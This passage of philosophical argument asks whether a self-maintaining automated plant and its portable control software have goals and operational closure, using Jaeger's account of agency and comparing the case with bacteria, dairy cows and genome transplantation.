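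Jaeger's argument about goals is stronger than his argument about closure, but it still has a gap. He says that an organism's agency is grounded in its ability to make itself, and that the goal of continuing to exist comes with that ability. If so, an automated plant that really made itself would acquire the goal by doing so and would not need it beforehand. Jaeger could answer that the plant's program would still be following someone's instructions to keep the plant running. A bacterium follows nobody's instructions, but it too repairs itself because its inherited mechanisms make it do so. The tests for closure cannot settle whether the source of a mechanism matters when the mechanism works in the same way, because that is a question about the nature of goals.

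A plant can serve its owners and still maintain itself. People have bred dairy cows to produce far more milk than their calves need, and the cows depend on farmers in many other ways, but their cells are as operationally closed as those of any wild animal.

### Software that could move elsewhere

The remaining reply relies on software being portable. Jaeger points out that an algorithm can be stored, erased and reloaded without affecting its performance, so the algorithm spends no energy on persisting. If the program that runs the plant could move to a rented data centre, the program and the plant would seem separable, however closely they work together.

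Portability alone doesn't break the loop between a program and the hardware it maintains, just as an agent still depends on its own notes after its files are copied. If the program that runs the plant stops and nothing replaces it, the machines there still fail one by one, even if a copy is running elsewhere.

The program depends less on the plant when another site is available and someone would move the program there, because losing the plant then interrupts the program but does not end it. An observer who follows the program from machine to machine over several years will find that it does not depend on the plant, so no closed network contains both. An observer who follows the controlling activity at this plant will still find a closed network, since that activity stops when the plant does. As with the agent's restarts, the observer has to choose which of the two to follow and keep to that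 choice.

If a program can survive the loss of its plant by running at another site, its closure depends on who maintains that site. If technicians do, the program survives because of outside upkeep, as it would if it sold its work and rented machines with the income. If the other site is a second plant that maintains itself, and each site can reload the other's program and rebuild its machines, the two may form one larger closed network. That network would not depend on any particular building, but the program would still depend on the network as a whole.

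Biologists can also separate information from machinery in cells. The team that made the designed bacterium had earlier replaced the whole genome of one species with that of another, and the recipient cell then grew as the second species. The transplanted genome needed a working cell, which came from a line of cells that had maintained themselves. A program that leaves its plant also needs working machines at its destination, but today people would have built and repaired all of them.
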